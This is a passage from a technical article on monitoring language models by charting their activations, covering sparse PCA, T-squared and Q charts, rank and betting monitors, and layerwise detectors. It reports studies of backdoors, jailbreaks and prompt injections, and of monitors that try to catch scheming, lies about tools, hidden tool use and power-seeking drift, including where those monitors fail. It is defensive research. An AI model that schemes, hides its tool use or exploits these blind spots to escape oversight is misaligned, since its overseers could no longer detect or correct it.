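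If *a* and *b* each have a variance of 1, the three variables have variances of 1, 2 and 1, or 4 in total. Multiplying the data by the loadings in the usual way, as **XP**, gives two scores with a variance of 2.5 each. These variances add up to 5, so the components appear to explain 125% of the total, because the usual formula counts part of the middle variable's variation twice.

The reconstruction is wrong as well. When *a* is 2 and *b* is 0, the observation is (2, 2, 0), which is 2.83 times the first component. The usual formula still gives the second component a score of 1.41, because the middle variable is high. Adding the two contributions gives a reconstruction of (2, 3, 1) and a Q of 2, although the observation fits the model perfectly.

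Part I of the series replaces the usual scores with those that rebuild the data with the least squared error:

**T** = **XP**(**P**ᵀ**P**)⁻¹, with residual **E** = **X** − **TP**ᵀ

The matrix **P**ᵀ**P** measures how much the components overlap, and multiplying by its inverse removes the double counting. In the example, the scores become 2.83 and 0, and the residual becomes zero. The variance explained is one minus the share left in the residual, so it is 100% here. For orthogonal loadings of length 1, **P**ᵀ**P** is the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to the usual one.

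The correction makes scores somewhat harder to interpret, because the weights that produce the corrected scores, **P**(**P**ᵀ**P**)⁻¹, can be non-zero outside a component's own support. The first component in the example has a loading of zero on the third variable, but its corrected score is 0.94 times the first variable, plus 0.47 times the second, minus 0.47 times the third. A fault in the third variable alone would therefore change the first component's score. With long chains of overlapping supports, a score might depend on hundreds of coordinates even if each component has only 20 non-zero loadings. Components whose supports do not overlap avoid this problem, although their scores can still be correlated, as in the four-coordinate example.

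### Errors from computing components one at a time

Deflation can also put variation into a coordinate that never contained it. In Part II's example with the same three variables, subtracting the first component, even when it is fitted with exactly the right loadings, leaves −*b*/2 in the first variable, *b*/2 in the second and *b* in the third, although the first variable originally had nothing to do with *b*. If *b* were the severity of a disease, a researcher who looked at the next component could mistake the first variable for a marker of it. The example has no noise, and Part II calls so clean a case unlikely in practice, but the subtraction would transfer variation in the same way if the data were noisy.

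A related problem occurs when variables outnumber observations. The data then vary in only some of the possible directions, and a sparse loading vector usually points partly outside them. Subtracting its component from the data adds a direction that the original data lacked, and later components can fit it. Camacho and colleagues call the result an artefact. They measured it on noise-free mixtures of three chemical spectra, scoring each recovered loading vector from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

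| Method | Match of third component | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Witten, with deflation | 0.48 | 2.0% |
| Witten, with uncorrelated scores instead of deflation | 0.99 | 3.2% |
| Zou | 0.95 | 4.2% |

Witten's method with deflation left the least variation unexplained but recovered the third component worst. Artefacts made up 78% of that component's variance. In 100 further simulations, with 50 observations of 200 variables each, artefacts sometimes accounted for all the variance in the fourth and fifth components. The paper concludes that the variance captured is not a generally valid way to judge a sparse model. This matters for any method that chooses the number of loadings by the variance they explain, such as the forward search.

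A laboratory data set gave similar results. It contained 23 mixtures of five known chemicals, with 634 measurements of each mixture. Only two of the five sparse components resembled a pure chemical's spectrum, even though the pure chemicals were used to set the right number of non-zero loadings.

The size of the reference sample determines how far this evidence applies to activations. A million token vectors far outnumber the 4,096 coordinates, so deflation will hardly ever introduce directions that are absent from the data, but it could with only 720 hourly averages. The transfer between overlapping components can happen with any amount of data, and Camacho and colleagues' measure of artefacts cannot detect it.

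They consider deflation safe for computing components whose supports don't overlap. Zou's method fits all the components at once, so it needs no deflation. Camacho Páez, Smilde and colleagues (2025), in *All sparse PCA models are wrong, but some are useful. Part III*, judge it the best of the algorithms in the series. They think it avoids large artefacts because of its orthonormal matrix (**A** in the notation above), but say that how this matrix restricts the possible solutions is still poorly understood.

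### What sparsity changes about an alarm

With the corrections in place, we can work out whether sparse components change which observations raise an alarm. Let **x** be a new observation, measured from the reference mean, and **S** the covariance matrix of the coordinates. The corrected scores are (**P**ᵀ**P**)⁻¹**P**ᵀ**x**, and their covariance matrix is (**P**ᵀ**P**)⁻¹**P**ᵀ**SP**(**P**ᵀ**P**)⁻¹. Putting both into the definition of T-squared, the factors of **P**ᵀ**P** cancel:

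*T*² = **x**ᵀ**P**(**P**ᵀ**SP**)⁻¹**P**ᵀ**x**

Now replace the components with any other *k* components that span the same subspace, meaning that the two sets can produce exactly the same reconstructions. Mathematically, this replaces **P** with **PM**, where **M** is an invertible matrix. Then **M** cancels too:

**x**ᵀ**PM**(**M**ᵀ**P**ᵀ**SPM**)⁻¹**M**ᵀ**P**ᵀ**x** = **x**ᵀ**P**(**P**ᵀ**SP**)⁻¹**P**ᵀ**x**

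T-squared therefore depends only on the subspace. Q computed with the corrected residual does too, because it is the squared distance from **x** to the nearest point in that subspace.

In the four-coordinate example, the two sparse components span the same plane as the original dense component and a second dense one, which contrasts the first pair of coordinates with the second pair. Suppose the first coordinate rises by 3 and the others stay at their means.

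| | Dense components | Sparse components |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings of component 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| Loadings of component 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |
| Scores | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.12 and 0 |
| T-squared (limit 13.8) | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Q (limit 1.4) | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Both sets of scores give the same two alarms. The dense scores spread the shift over two components that each involve all four coordinates, whereas the sparse scores confine it to the first pair. Engineers who check the sparse scores one by one would still miss the shift, because the first score is only 1.5 standard deviations from its mean. It is unusual because the second score, which normally moves with it, stayed at zero. Given that second score, the first should vary with a standard deviation of 0.44, so a value of 2.12 is 4.8 standard deviations from its expected value.

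Rotating principal components within their subspace leaves every alarm unchanged, so sparsity can improve detection only by changing to a better subspace. Engineers who are satisfied with the alarms from ordinary components can rotate those components until most loadings are small. Few of the rotated loadings would be exactly zero, so the result would be harder to read than a sparse component.

Moving the subspace can also make detection worse. Twenty components with 20 loadings each involve at most 400 of the 4,096 coordinates. The remaining coordinates, at least 3,696 of them, can affect only the Q chart. Each adds its own squared deviation to Q, so its contribution is easy to identify. But Q also contains all their normal variation, including patterns that dense components would have captured, and this variation could easily hide a small shift among them.

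The best argument that sparse loadings improve detection applies to small samples. Nabhan and colleagues point out that ordinary components can be very poor estimates when there are many variables and the true patterns involve only a few of them. A sparse method fits less noise in that case. The argument is fairly strong for a reference sample of 720 hourly averages, but much weaker for millions of token vectors, which are enough to estimate ordinary components well even though the tokens are dependent.

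### Trials on industrial processes

Several groups have tested sparse components on simulated plants, mainly to improve diagnosis. Gajjar, Kulahci and Palazoglu (2018), in *Real-time fault detection and diagnosis using sparse principal component analysis*, compared sparse and ordinary components on an artificial example and on the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant from the previous section. They report that their method for choosing the number of non-zero loadings made the components considerably easier to interpret, with little loss of variance.

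Palazoglu and Kulahci built such a model from 960 normal observations of 33 variables from the same plant. One sparse component linked the reactor's temperature controls to the flow of ingredient D, a connection they had not expected. For fault detection, they switched to a variant of the method that keeps the scores uncorrelated, which avoids the T-squared error described above. Fourteen of its components explained 85% of the variance.

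They illustrate the charts with a single fault and give no detection rates. To diagnose faults, they feed the scores and residuals to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, trained on examples of faults. So sparsity alone would not explain a good diagnosis. Engineers watching a language model for unfamiliar drift would also have no such examples to train on.

In *Fault Detection and Root Cause Diagnosis Using Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, Rahoma (2021) chose the number of non-zero loadings that gave a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate on a simulated heated tank. Most sparse methods instead seek the sparsest structure that still captures enough variance. Rahoma reports better diagnosis than with three other ways of finding the loadings. Choosing the loadings this way requires examples of faults, and the result may overstate the method's performance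 if the test faults resemble those used for tuning. Two other versions in the thesis don't need fault examples. They estimate how uncertain each loading is and set it to zero if it could plausibly be zero. For one of the tank's faults, their Q charts had detection rates of 99.3% and 95.8%.

Sparse components can also be used to divide a plant into parts. *Sparse PCA Support Exploration of Process Structures for Decentralized Fault Detection* does this for a simulated vinyl acetate plant. The paper reports that the resulting charts, which follow groups of related variables, give physical insight into where a fault began. The same approach would be attractive for a language model with dozens of layers. But if nothing connects the charts, they will miss faults that break the relationship between groups, such as the observation (2, 2, −2, −2) above. The false alarms of the separate charts would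 also add up.

Nabhan and colleagues provide the most informative comparison because they tested sparsity separately from robustness to outliers in the reference sample. Their model treats each observation as a combination of a few hidden variables plus noise, and assumes that both the loadings and the noise follow Laplace distributions. A Laplace distribution is sharply peaked at zero, which affects the loadings much as an L1 penalty would. Its tails are heavier than a normal distribution's, so using it for the noise gives extreme observations less influence on the estimates.

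One chart monitors the hidden variables, as T-squared does, and another monitors the noise, as Q does. After an alarm, the method looks for the hidden variable that moved, then tests which measured variables have non-zero loadings on it. This diagnosis assumes only one hidden variable moves at a time. The model also assumes the measured variables fall into separate groups with no correlation between them. That is a strong assumption for a network whose layers combine information from across the text.

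In simulations with 500 variables, the two most important hidden variables each affected a group of 20. The training data contained 500 observations, of which 10% or 20% were outliers, and every chart was set to give a false alarm once in 200 observations on average. The simulations then shifted the first hidden variable by up to two standard deviations. Charts on robust sparse components detected the shifts fastest, and charts on ordinary components performed poorly throughout. With 10% outliers, making the components only robust or only sparse helped about equally. With 20%, robustness helped more.

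Another test of the method used data based on a real inspection process for buckypaper, a thin sheet made of carbon nanotubes. A laser measurement produces a spectrum of 512 values, and the defects affect narrow segments of it. The table gives the average number of spectra before each method detected a defect, over 1,000 runs.

| Components | Defect 1 | Defect 2 | Defect 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.6 | 17.2 | 19.7 |
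| Sparse only | 20.1 | 18.9 | 10.6 |
| Robust only | 12.1 | 16.0 | 9.6 |
| Robust and sparse | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

The chart that was only robust detected all three defects faster than the chart that was only sparse. For the second defect, using sparse components was slightly slower than using ordinary ones. The chart that combined both features was much faster than all the others, which suggests that sparse estimation works well once outliers no longer distort it. But the paper does not report false alarm rates for this test, and a chart with a lower control limit would detect defects sooner because it gives more alarms, both true and false. The other charts were all versions of the same method with one or both features removed, so the results do not show how it compares with the best sparse or robust charts by other researchers.

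The buckypaper test also favours sparsity because each defect occupies a narrow part of the spectrum. By contrast, fine-tuning could shift thousands of a language model's activations slightly, and then no short list of coordinates would describe the change. *Dynamic Robust Sparse Modeling and Sampling of High-Dimensional Data Streams* (Nabhan, 2019) adds a version for processes whose normal behaviour changes over time, which updates its components as new data arrive.

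All these trials concern industrial processes, most of them simulated. No published trial appears to compute sparse principal components from a language model's activations, chart T-squared and Q on them, and measure both drift detection and false alarms. A first trial would need to compare sparse components with ordinary ones, using the same number of scores and the same false alarm rate, to separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of charting activations at all.

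## The case for rank-based charts, distance scores and behavioural monitoring

T-squared and Q describe normal operation with a mean, a covariance matrix and a few components. Other monitors require fewer assumptions about the data, or chart the model's behaviour instead of its activations. Researchers have tested several of these monitors on language models, but have not done so with charts on sparse components.

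### Ranks instead of formulas

The formulas for the T-squared and Q limits assume normal data. Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2023), in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, avoid that assumption by charting ranks. Their method is for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. They monitor the embedding, the values in the last hidden layer, because they consider raw inputs too complex to monitor and the final output often too uninformative.

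The method rests on data depth, a measure of how central a point is within a reference sample. Statisticians have defined it in several ways:

- **Halfspace depth.** Draw every possible line (in higher dimensions, every hyperplane) through the point and find the smallest share of the reference sample that lies on one side. A point in the middle of a symmetrical cloud has a depth of about 0.5, and a point outside the cloud has a depth of 0.
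- **Mahalanobis depth.** This is 1/(1 + *T*²), with T-squared calculated from all the variables.
- **Projection depth.** Look at the data along every direction, and measure how far the point is from the median relative to the typical distance. The direction in which the point is most extreme determines its depth. An asymmetric version measures the spread on each side of the median separately.

The chart plots *r*, the share of reference observations whose depth is no greater than the new observation's. If 40 of 2,000 reference observations are at least as far out as the new one, *r* is 0.02, and a chart with a false alarm rate of 0.05 raises an alarm. When new data come from the same distribution as the reference sample, *r* falls at or below 0.05 about 5% of the time, whatever the distribution's shape.

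Ranking by Mahalanobis depth puts observations in the same order as ranking by T-squared, so a rank chart that uses this depth is a T-squared chart with a limit measured from the data, the default recommended earlier for activations. Other depth measures matter only if the normal data form a lopsided or otherwise irregular shape.

A poor choice of depth measure can make the chart miss every novel point. Malinovskaya and colleagues simulated a small network with a three-dimensional embedding and 100 reference points per class. They tried several depth measures, including simplicial depth, which is zero for any point outside the reference cloud. In one class, 24% of the reference points also had a depth of zero. All the novel points were assigned to that class, so *r* could never fall below 0.24 for a novel point, and the chart detected none of them. With most of the other depth measures, it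 detected all of them.

The main experiment used small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had 16 neurons in its embedding layer and classified 90% of 10,000 test images correctly. The novel images were 400 photographs of kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets, all outside the ten classes. The researchers set the false alarm rate to 5% and tried eight versions of depth.

| Reference images per class | Alarms on normal test images | Alarms on novel images |
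|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47–54% | 89–93% |
| 3,000 | 39–46% | 84–90% |
| 4,000 | 30–37% | 73–83% |

The chart detected most of the novel images, but gave six to eleven times as many false alarms as intended. Some of these were arguably useful, because the network had misclassified 958 of the test images and the chart flagged about 92% of those. But it also flagged 25% to 49% of the images the network had classified correctly.

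The choice of reference sample probably explains much of this. For each class, Malinovskaya and colleagues used the training images on which the network was most confident. With 5,000 training images per class, a reference sample of 2,000 contains only the most confident 40%, so an ordinary test image looks unusual by comparison. Larger samples include images on which the network was less confident, so the alarms in both columns fall. The rank chart makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it still needs a reference sample that resembles normal traffic.

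The results also suggest that shape mattered little here. With 4,000 reference images, Mahalanobis depth, which ranks points in the same order as T-squared, raised alarms on 34% of normal images and 79% of novel ones. The more flexible asymmetric projection depth that the paper recommends raised alarms on 31% of normal images and the same share of novel ones.

Language models raise two further problems. They have no fixed set of classes, although engineers could sort traffic by language or task. The paper reports that a single merged reference sample worked only in simpler cases. Activation vectors are also far longer than 16 numbers. A sample of 720 hourly averages cannot surround a new point in 4,096 dimensions, so halfspace depth would be zero for practically every new vector. Engineers would have to calculate depth from a few component scores, so they would be using ranks to set limits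 for components, not to replace them.

A rank is nearly useless for diagnosis. It doesn't show which coordinates changed, and *r* is zero for every observation beyond the edge of the reference sample, however far beyond it lies. Projection depth is a partial exception because it identifies the direction in which an observation is most extreme. An engineer could read that direction's weights like loadings, but normally none of them would be zero.

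### Betting on what has changed

All these charts define in advance what counts as unusual. A chart of one direction detects shifts along it quickly but misses all others, while a chart of 20 components covers more but reacts more slowly. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this trade-off by letting the monitor learn the direction as it runs. Choosing a direction after looking at the data would normally invalidate the false alarm rate, because it is possible to find a direction in which the data look unusual.

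Their solution is to treat monitoring as a series of bets:

1. Using only past observations, the monitor chooses a function *f* that ought to give higher values after the suspected shift than before it.
2. The next observation arrives. The return on the bet is *f* of that observation minus the average of *f* over a calibration set, which is a sample of normal data kept separate from the choice of *f*.
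3. The monitor updates its winnings, *M*, with the formula *M*_t = (1 + *M*_(t−1))(1 + λ*r*_t), where *r*_t is the return (not the rank above) and λ is a stake small enough to prevent bankruptcy.
4. When *M* reaches 1/α, the monitor raises an alarm.

If nothing has changed, the return averages zero whatever the function, because the monitor chose the function before seeing the observation. Suppose α is 0.001, so the limit is 1,000. If every return were zero, *M* would grow by one with each observation and reach the limit at the thousandth. More generally, the average run length without a change is at least 1/α. If a shift makes each return 0.4 and the stake is 0.5, *M* grows by about 20% per observation, and the alarm comes after 29 observations even if *M* starts from zero.

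The guarantee is exact only if the normal average of *f* is known. With a finite calibration set it holds approximately, though Zhou and colleagues found that false alarms were well controlled with as few as 30 calibration observations. In three real streams of text and images, including data from software that writes clinical notes, the adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. The theory assumes independent observations, so it would suit separate conversations better than consecutive tokens.

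Some of the monitors learned *f* from embeddings, so their alarms came without an explanation. Others bet on concepts that a language model had proposed in plain words. These concept monitors were fastest when the shift was narrow and easy to describe, and their alarms identified the concept that had changed. For an engineer who wants to know what users have started to ask, a named concept is more useful than a list of 20 coordinates, but it doesn't show which part of the model changed.

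The same approach could produce a list of coordinates if engineers applied it to activation vectors and allowed *f* to use only a few entries of each. The approach would select coordinates that separate new data from old, whereas sparse components contain coordinates that captured variance in the reference sample, which may have little to do with the shift.

### Distances at every layer

Some monitors score each prompt by how far its activations are from normal, rather than looking for slow drift. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, calculate such a score before the model begins its answer. They use it to look for backdoors (hidden behaviours learned in training that a trigger in the prompt sets off), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and prompt injections (instructions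 hidden in a document or email the model reads).

At the last token of the prompt, the method subtracts the residual stream before each layer from the residual stream after it. The difference, **δ**, is what that layer added. From 200 ordinary examples, the method estimates the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of each coordinate of **δ**. The score for the layer is then

*s* = √[ Σ_j ((δ_j − μ_j)/σ_j)² ]

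This is a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations between coordinates. Ignoring them lets the method work with only 200 examples.

A model with 32 layers gives 32 scores per prompt. The method standardises these and combines them into one T-squared-like distance, this time allowing for correlations between layers. Even a 32 × 32 covariance matrix is unreliable when estimated from 200 examples, so Min and colleagues apply Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which averages the estimated matrix with a much simpler matrix, using weights calculated from the data. If the combined distance exceeds its limit, the system declines to answer.

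The backdoor test covered 14 combinations of task and attack on each of four models. The table gives the average share of attacks that still succeeded. Llama 3 and the larger Qwen model each had one combination in which the backdoored behaviour appeared even without the trigger, and the paper's headline averages exclude these two combinations.

| Model | Successful attacks, all combinations | Successful attacks, with exclusions | False alarms |
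|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.7% |

Without any defence, nearly all the attacks succeeded. The same method detected 92–100% of jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted AI and every prompt injection written in ordinary text. It did so without examples of attacks, as an engineer watching for unfamiliar drift would have to.

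The method's weak point is its false alarm rate, which Min and colleagues set at 10% but found to be higher in all four models. They attribute the excess to the small calibration set, but chance alone would be as likely to give a rate below 10% as above it. A likelier cause is that the method scores each calibration example against means and standard deviations computed partly from that example. It leaves the example out only when computing the covariance of the layer scores. With 200 normally distributed examples, this reuse makes the squared distance of a new prompt about 2% larger, on average, than that of a calibration example. For 4,096 independent coordinates, 2% is nearly one standard deviation of the squared distance, although correlations between real coordinates would reduce the effect. Setting the limits on separate data, as recommended for Q, should remove the effect.

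Even 10% would be far too high for a chart of live traffic. Averaging the scores over an hour would help, but less than averaging the activations before scoring them, for the same reason as with T-squared.

Jailbreaks produced their largest deviations in early layers, prompt injections in the middle, and most backdoors in the middle or late layers. When Min and colleagues monitored only the third layer from the end, the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.9% to 14.2%, but on Gemma it fell from 0.7% to 0.1%. A chart of one layer might therefore work very well or miss a large change, and engineers would not know which in advance.

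### Small variances and the Q chart

Min and colleagues divide by the standard deviation because, they say, the most informative anomalies appear in low-variance coordinates, which barely move on ordinary prompts and shift a lot on harmful ones. Their results are for the complete score, so the evidence for this claim is indirect. If it is true, the leading principal components could easily leave out these coordinates, because those components are chosen for their large variance.

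A Q chart measures the variation that the leading components leave out, but it may give too little weight to shifts in coordinates that normally vary little. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 0.1. A shift of 0.5 in the second is five standard deviations, yet it adds at most 0.25 to Q. If the components don't capture the first coordinate's normal variation, that variation could hide the shift. If engineers standardise the coordinates before finding the components, the same shift can add up to 25.

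With standardised coordinates, there is a simple relationship between the layer score and the charts. For ordinary components,

*s*² = *t*₁² + … + *t*_k² + *Q*

The layer score is therefore what Q would be if engineers kept no components. Keeping some makes it possible to distinguish the two invented lots from the first section, whose standardised values were (2, −2) and (2, 2). *s*² is 8 for both, but with one component kept, Q is 0 for the lot that follows the usual pattern and 8 for the lot that breaks it. A direction can have low variance even when it runs across coordinates that each vary a lot, and a diagonal distance cannot detect a shift along such a direction.

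In return, the diagonal distance is easy to break down by coordinate, because each coordinate contributes one term to *s*² that depends on no other coordinate. An engineer can list the largest terms and know that those coordinates themselves deviated. This is harder with Q. In the earlier four-coordinate example, a shift in the first coordinate left a residual in all four, (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5).

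Another option is to improve the reconstruction itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) replaces the components with a second language model. The method fine-tunes this model on ordinary text to match the suspect model's activations at every layer, minimising the summed squared differences. The ordinary text contains no triggers for hidden behaviour, so the second model never learns to reproduce that behaviour. On a new prompt, a large difference between the two models' activations suggests computation that the ordinary text did not exercise. The difference still has one entry per coordinate, as the residual in Q does, but the monitor has to run a second model on everything it checks.

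### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Distance scores detect unfamiliar inputs, many of which are harmless. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much these scores add to a guard model, a classifier that judges whether a conversation is safe. They trained guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour, then tested them on those seven. They set the alarm threshold to allow alarms on 1% of familiar, safe conversations. To compute the distance, they fitted a normal distribution to the guard model's final-layer activations. They then added each conversation's weighted Mahalanobis distance to its guard model score. The table gives the detection rates with Gemma 2 9B.

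| Misbehaviour | Guard model | Guard model plus distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The distance score helped with every kind of misbehaviour, but the last three were still almost undetectable. According to Feng and colleagues, a network's representations can lose distinctions that made no difference in its training data, which could partly explain this result. A conversation may be new in a way that the charted layer does not record, just as no sensor in the simulated chemical plant measured the temperature of ingredient D.

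They also plotted principal components of the activations of a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5-32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line running from safe to unsafe, and the distance score gave the largest relative improvement in detection for conversations far from that line. This is the most direct support for a Q chart on a language model's activations, since Q would measure the distance from that line. However, the relative comparison overstates the benefit, because any improvement on a detection rate of zero counts as infinite. For Gemma, the largest gains in percentage points were for jailbreaks and scheming.

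Feng and colleagues then translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the version that also used the distance score flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the distance, the rate fell to 7.6% and average detection of misbehaviour stayed the same. The alarms were false for a safety filter, but a chart of drift in traffic ought to react if users suddenly switch to Swahili.

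Other tests of activation distances have also given mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) used models trained to behave differently depending on whether a prompt involves a character called Alice or one called Bob. It fitted detectors to activations from Alice prompts and tested whether they could pick out Bob prompts. The detectors worked very well on some tasks but not on all. The research group EleutherAI later warned that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that the group's methods would not reliably detect.

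EleutherAI also tried replacing raw activations with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. Detection was about as good as with Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. A sparse description might make alarms easier to read, but sparse components may well not make them noticeably more accurate either, since sparsity alone does not change T-squared or Q, as shown earlier.

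### Charting behaviour

Feng and colleagues also tested a detector that needs only the text of a conversation. It scores each conversation by its perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on familiar, safe conversations predicts it. Combined with the guard model, this detector caught an average of 36.3% of misbehaviour across the same seven kinds, almost as much as the version with activation distances, and flagged only 10.9% of the Swahili conversations. If text works nearly as well, there should be a good reason for the extra work of recording activations.

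Xie, who proposed the charts of refusals and calibration described in the first section, would start from the text on principle, because auditors can check the record of prompts, responses and feedback. Xie adds that after an alarm, engineers should doubt any accuracy guarantees they established beforehand.

An alarm on a behavioural chart needs little interpretation, whereas engineers have to investigate a T-squared of 23 to learn what it means. Suppose a model normally refuses 2% of requests, and engineers chart the rate in batches of 5,000 independent conversations. The upper three-sigma limit is about 2.6%. If the true rate rises to 3%, each batch has about a 95% chance of raising an alarm, which engineers can read directly as a rise in refusals.

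However, the engineer has to choose the scores in advance. A chart of refusals will not react if the model starts to flatter its users or write insecure code. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to fixed scores in general. A chart of activations therefore remains attractive, because it could react to a change for which nobody wrote a score. A behavioural score also does not show whether a change came from the model or its users unless the prompts stay the same.

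*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* gives a model the same prompts before and after an update and uses another model to classify the answers. One set has 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings; for example, one asks whether the model would take more resources than its task needs. A second set asks whether the model would accept being stopped or modified, and a third contains harmful requests.

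Each version of the model answers every prompt twice, which shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed, as a Phase I reference sample does. For self-interest, the difference between the two rounds was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance at the 5% level. On the first two sets, the test could reliably detect changes of about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. Detecting smaller changes takes far more data. For example, telling a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

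The choice of questions matters as much as their number. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change even though self-interest did. T-squared similarly loses sensitivity when it sums many components and only one has shifted.

To test the instrument, the study fine-tuned models on medical advice containing different proportions of harmful answers. When 75% of the answers were harmful, one model's rate of acceptable answers on self-interest fell by 1.2 percentage points, which is within the noise, if it could reason first, and by 30.4 points with reasoning switched off. A team that tested the model only in its default mode, with reasoning on, would have missed nearly all of the change.

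It was also worth recording whether the model ran out of tokens before answering. The original model almost never did. After fine-tuning on correct advice, it ran out at least once on 30% of the questions, and after fine-tuning on entirely harmful advice, on 40%. Counting unfinished answers would have shown that someone had changed the model, but not whether the change was harmful.

The study also measured activations along directions associated with particular traits. With 75% harmful training data, activations moved 71% as far along the power-seeking direction as they did with entirely harmful data. The study took these measurements with reasoning switched off, when the model's answers also showed the drift. It is still unknown whether a chart of activations would have detected the drift with reasoning switched on, which can hide it in the answers.

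Harmless training also changed the activations substantially. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading without making the model's answers on self-interest worse, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by adding harmful answers. A chart of that reading could easily have raised an alarm over a harmless update. To separate the two effects, the study compared each model trained on harmful answers with one trained on correct answers to the same questions. A company could make the same comparison before releasing its own update, but not for a change it didn't know about.

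## Do heavy-tailed activations break the control limits?

The formulas for the T-squared and Q limits assume normally distributed scores. Activations often have heavy tails, meaning they produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution with the same variance would. Limits measured from data don't need this assumption, but heavy tails still make the charts that use them less sensitive and can distort the components.

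### The cost of a heavy tail

If a score is normally distributed, limits 3.29 standard deviations either side of its mean give a false alarm rate of 0.001. A t distribution with five degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. If the score follows that distribution, scaled to the same variance, the same limits give a false alarm rate of about 0.008. A service that charts a million tokens a day would get about 8,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

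The formula's error grows as the target false alarm rate falls. For a target of 0.00001, the limits under normal theory are at 4.42 standard deviations. The t-distributed score falls outside them with a probability of 0.0023, which is 230 times the target rate.

Setting the limit from the data would bring the false-alarm rate back to 0.001, but the limit would then be 5.32 standard deviations. If a fault shifted the score by four standard deviations, a normally distributed score would exceed its limit on 76% of observations, while the heavy-tailed score would exceed its wider limit on only 7%.

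Statisticians usually describe how heavy a distribution's tails are by its excess kurtosis. This is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a normal distribution and 6 for the t distribution above.

### How extreme activations get

Most measurements of extreme activations come from research on quantisation, because a single huge value forces a low-precision number format to cover a range that is otherwise almost empty. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran 24 open models on the same 5,000 texts. The table gives the reported peak for five of these models and the median absolute value in the same activation vector.

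| Model | Peak | Median in the same vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 |
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 696,320 | 31.2 |

A common definition of a massive activation is a value above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median of its vector. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one. Qwen2.5-1.5B did not, because its peak is only about 570 times the median. In 22 models, the largest value was in the residual stream, where engineers would probably place a chart. The peaks recurred when Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement on random subsets of 1,000 texts for four models, and the standard deviation of the peak was at most about 10% of its average.

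*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) also found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The study recorded activations only at the words it was examining, so its data would not include a massive activation on a special start token. This might partly explain the low figure for Llama.

A maximum doesn't show how often a coordinate takes extreme values. To measure this, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) calculated each coordinate's kurtosis in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*. It spiked above 30 in Qwen2.5, particularly in the projections, the matrix multiplications that carry information into and out of attention. Qwen2.5 uses softmax attention, in which the weights that a token gives to earlier tokens must add up to 1. In models with linear attention, which drops this rule, kurtosis stayed below 10, though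 10 is still more than the t distribution's 6.

The sources disagree about which layers have the heaviest tails. Dong and colleagues found that outliers often accumulate in the last four layers, whereas *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports higher kurtosis in early layers. Chen and colleagues found no common depth for the peak, even within one family of models. Engineers therefore need to measure the tails in the layer they intend to chart.

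### Constant offsets and spikes

A large activation doesn't harm a chart if its size is constant, because the chart subtracts the mean. But constant offsets do cause trouble for sparse autoencoders, in which some dictionary features are "dead", meaning they never activate. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that almost no features were dead with GPT-2, but 72% were with AlphaFold3, a protein structure prediction model.

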